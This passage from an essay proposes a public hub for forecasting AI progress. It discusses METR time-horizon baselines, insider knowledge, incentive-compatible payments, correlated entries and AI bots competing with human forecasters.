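The cautious forecaster's penalty is about a ninth of the "no change" baseline's but still larger than the trend baseline's. A hub that used only the "no change" baseline would credit this forecaster with skill that anyone could match by extending the trend line.

A baseline forecast depends heavily on which trend it extends. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025. By May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which implies doubling about every three months. At that rate, a 4-hour horizon would grow to about 58 hours in a year, compared with 13 hours under the seven-month rule. But the two measurements come from different versions of METR's tests, so a baseline shouldn't combine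 them.

A log scale suits this target, as a forecast from January 2026 shows. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put METR's 50% horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Measured in hours, the gap above 24 is nearly twice the gap below it, but measured in doublings the two are almost equal, at 0.74 and 0.68.

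Cotra's post also shows how noisy the outcome can be. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. If Cotra's forecast was bell-shaped on a log scale, its 95% interval spanned about 3.3 doublings. So METR was roughly as uncertain about a model it had already tested as Cotra was about nearly a year of progress. The longer tasks METR added in November may help, but a hub should still expect to learn little from any one measurement.

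### Inside knowledge

Staff at AI companies may know how a new model performs before anyone else. If they forecast honestly, their forecasts improve the ensemble and inform the public. But a good score that comes from seeing the result early is not evidence of skill at predicting next year's models.

The hub could ask entrants to declare their employers, rank insiders separately, and bar entrants from forecasting targets that their employers measure or control. The hub would lose some well-informed forecasts and couldn't easily catch people who lied. Revenue forecasts by employees of a listed company might break securities law. Entrants would also need to update their declarations regularly. For example, Cotra forecast METR's time horizon in January and was working at METR by early March.

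More disclosure would reduce the insiders' advantage. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on their own research tasks. From these data, Naam calculates that the METR-style horizon on 1 September, 26.7 hours, was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. An outsider who knew only the benchmark trend could have badly misjudged how much AI was speeding up research. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the company. A hub can't settle questions with redacted data, so it would need targets that companies or independent testers publish in full.

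### Forecasts that change the outcome

A flu forecast may lead people to get vaccinated, which would make the forecast too high. An AI forecast could persuade investors to fund a company or a government to restrict one, and a famous target could tempt developers to train for it. METR's time horizon may be especially easy to influence because the best models' results depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that solving one more task is almost enough to keep a new model on the trend line. It also suggests that Anthropic's models may have done worse on tasks of two to four hours because the company avoided training them on cybersecurity.

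These effects are probably small compared with ordinary forecast errors over three months, but they could matter over two years. Using several tests with hidden tasks would make it harder for one company to move the results, although outsiders would then find the tests harder to check. For policies, the hub could ask for one forecast that assumes a law passes and another that assumes it doesn't. Only one of them can be scored, and the organisers still couldn't tell how much the forecast had influenced the vote.

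### Prizes and gambling

A single prize for first place rewards forecasters for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose 40 people forecast one event, and all of them think it has a 20% chance. If they all report 20%, each has a 2.5% chance of winning the tie-break. If one of them reports 100% instead, that person wins whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 20%, but their expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.80.

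Paying for scores instead of ranks removes this incentive. Each team could receive

fee + rate × (average WIS of the other teams − own WIS)

A team can't affect the other teams' scores, so it expects to earn the most by reporting what it believes. Suppose three teams have average scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the fee is $1,000 and the rate is $2,000. They receive $1,300, $1,000 and $700. The payments always add up to the number of teams times the fee, so the sponsor knows the bill in advance.

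The weakness is that a terrible score could leave a team owing money, and few people would enter on those terms. But if the hub promises that nobody will owe anything, a team whose payment is already close to zero has little to lose by gambling. A low payment rate makes it unlikely that a team will fall that far, though it also reduces the reward for accuracy. Paying once a year for a team's average score across all its forecasts would also help, because a single lucky guess would count for less.

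### Copies that look like a crowd

Forty entrants using the same language model with slightly different instructions may provide little more information than one. The disease hubs had a milder version of this problem. When Dudley and Eisenberg relaxed their entry criteria to include up to 58 COVID-19 models and sorted them into as many as 20 groups, one group still contained 14 models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.86.

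They suggest combining similar models with each other before adding them to the ensemble. Suppose five copies of one model forecast 10 hours, and three independent teams forecast 20, 22 and 30. The median of all eight forecasts is 10 hours, but it is 21 if the copies count as one entry. The copies shouldn't count five times, though their forecast might still be right.

The hub could begin by allowing each team one entry in the ensemble and asking which AI models the team used. Later it could also group entries whose errors were highly correlated over the previous year or two. Grouping entries this way from the start would be a mistake, because after only a few outcomes, two independent forecasters can have highly correlated errors by chance.

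### Who pays and who decides

Paying 30 teams $1,000 each per round would cost $120,000 a year for four rounds. Repeated testing of AI models under fixed conditions might well cost more. Governments and foundations are better sponsors than AI companies, which have an interest in the results. If companies contribute, they could pay into a common fund that gives them no say over targets or rulings.

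The judges who rule on outcomes shouldn't enter forecasts or work for the organisation that runs the test. Most rulings would only require looking up a number, so three part-time judges might be enough. They would publish their reasons, hear objections for a fixed period and then close the question. If a closed ruling later turned out to be wrong, the hub could show a corrected score beside the official one, but reopening the question would let people argue about the ranking indefinitely.

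### AI systems as entrants

AI systems can forecast every target in every round, which would help with one of the hub's main problems. They also now do about as well as very good human forecasters on general questions.

FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, compares forecasting bots with a team of ten Pros, people whom Metaculus selected for their strong records. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores for a team of the best bots, where zero means that the bots matched the Pros:

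| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. The bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did in Q2 2025, and about 0.3% less in summer 2026. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to 6 points, so either team could be somewhat better.

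Human pros took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's Summer Cup in August, while the contest was still running. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing agents.

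On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. The institute had earlier extrapolated from past scores that parity would come in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027, so the trend predicted the timing well. Superforecasters expected slower progress. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median forecast in a February LEAP report was that AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028. That is a somewhat higher bar than parity.

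Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute also says its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. FutureEval's comparison is better evidence because its bots and Pros answer the same questions in the same season.

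*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies a different problem, which is that entrants can score well by copying a forecast they have been shown. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for its market questions. As of 11 August, it had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than that price. After correction for the number of tests, none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest, but anyone could have roughly matched their scores by copying the price. An AI hub that publishes its ensemble should therefore enter a third baseline that repeats the last published ensemble forecast.

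These results mostly concern elections, economics and other general subjects, so they don't show that AI systems can predict AI progress. They also provide little evidence about quantile forecasts, which ForecastBench planned to add in autumn 2026. Entrants keep changing, and a bot that switches to a new language model should start a new record because its old scores came from a different system.

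Hubs should also judge AI systems on live rounds. In a retrospective test, a language model may already know the answers from its training data, or its developers may keep whichever of many attempts happened to fit past data. Google's AI-written epidemic models did well in retrospective tests, but that doesn't show they would do well in a live hub. The Google Science AI entry in FluSight's 2025–26 season is a fairer test because the team had to submit its forecasts before the outcomes were known.

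### How much already exists

A new hub wouldn't have to build most of this itself:

| Project | What it already provides | What it lacks for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | a standing panel, monthly surveys, percentiles, proper scoring | enough questions that repeat and resolve soon |
| AI Digest survey | scored forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue | more than one round a year, a trend baseline |
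| Metaculus | dated forecasts, written rules, full distributions, regular bot contests | a fixed set of repeated AI targets |
| ForecastBench | frequent rounds, automatic resolution, public rankings | a focus on AI progress |
| METR | a measured target with public analysis code | a promise to keep old versions running and to test every leading model |
| Hubverse | tools for collecting and checking quantile forecasts | AI targets and forecasters |
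| AI Forecast Ledger | a public list of AI predictions, with archived news that bears on them | a common format and schedule |

LEAP is probably the best place to start. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panel for seven quantiles on the same dozen targets every quarter, use Hubverse's format, and accept forecasts from the AI systems that already enter ForecastBench. It would be harder to find a testing organisation that will keep an old benchmark running for two more years, because its staff would rather build the next one.
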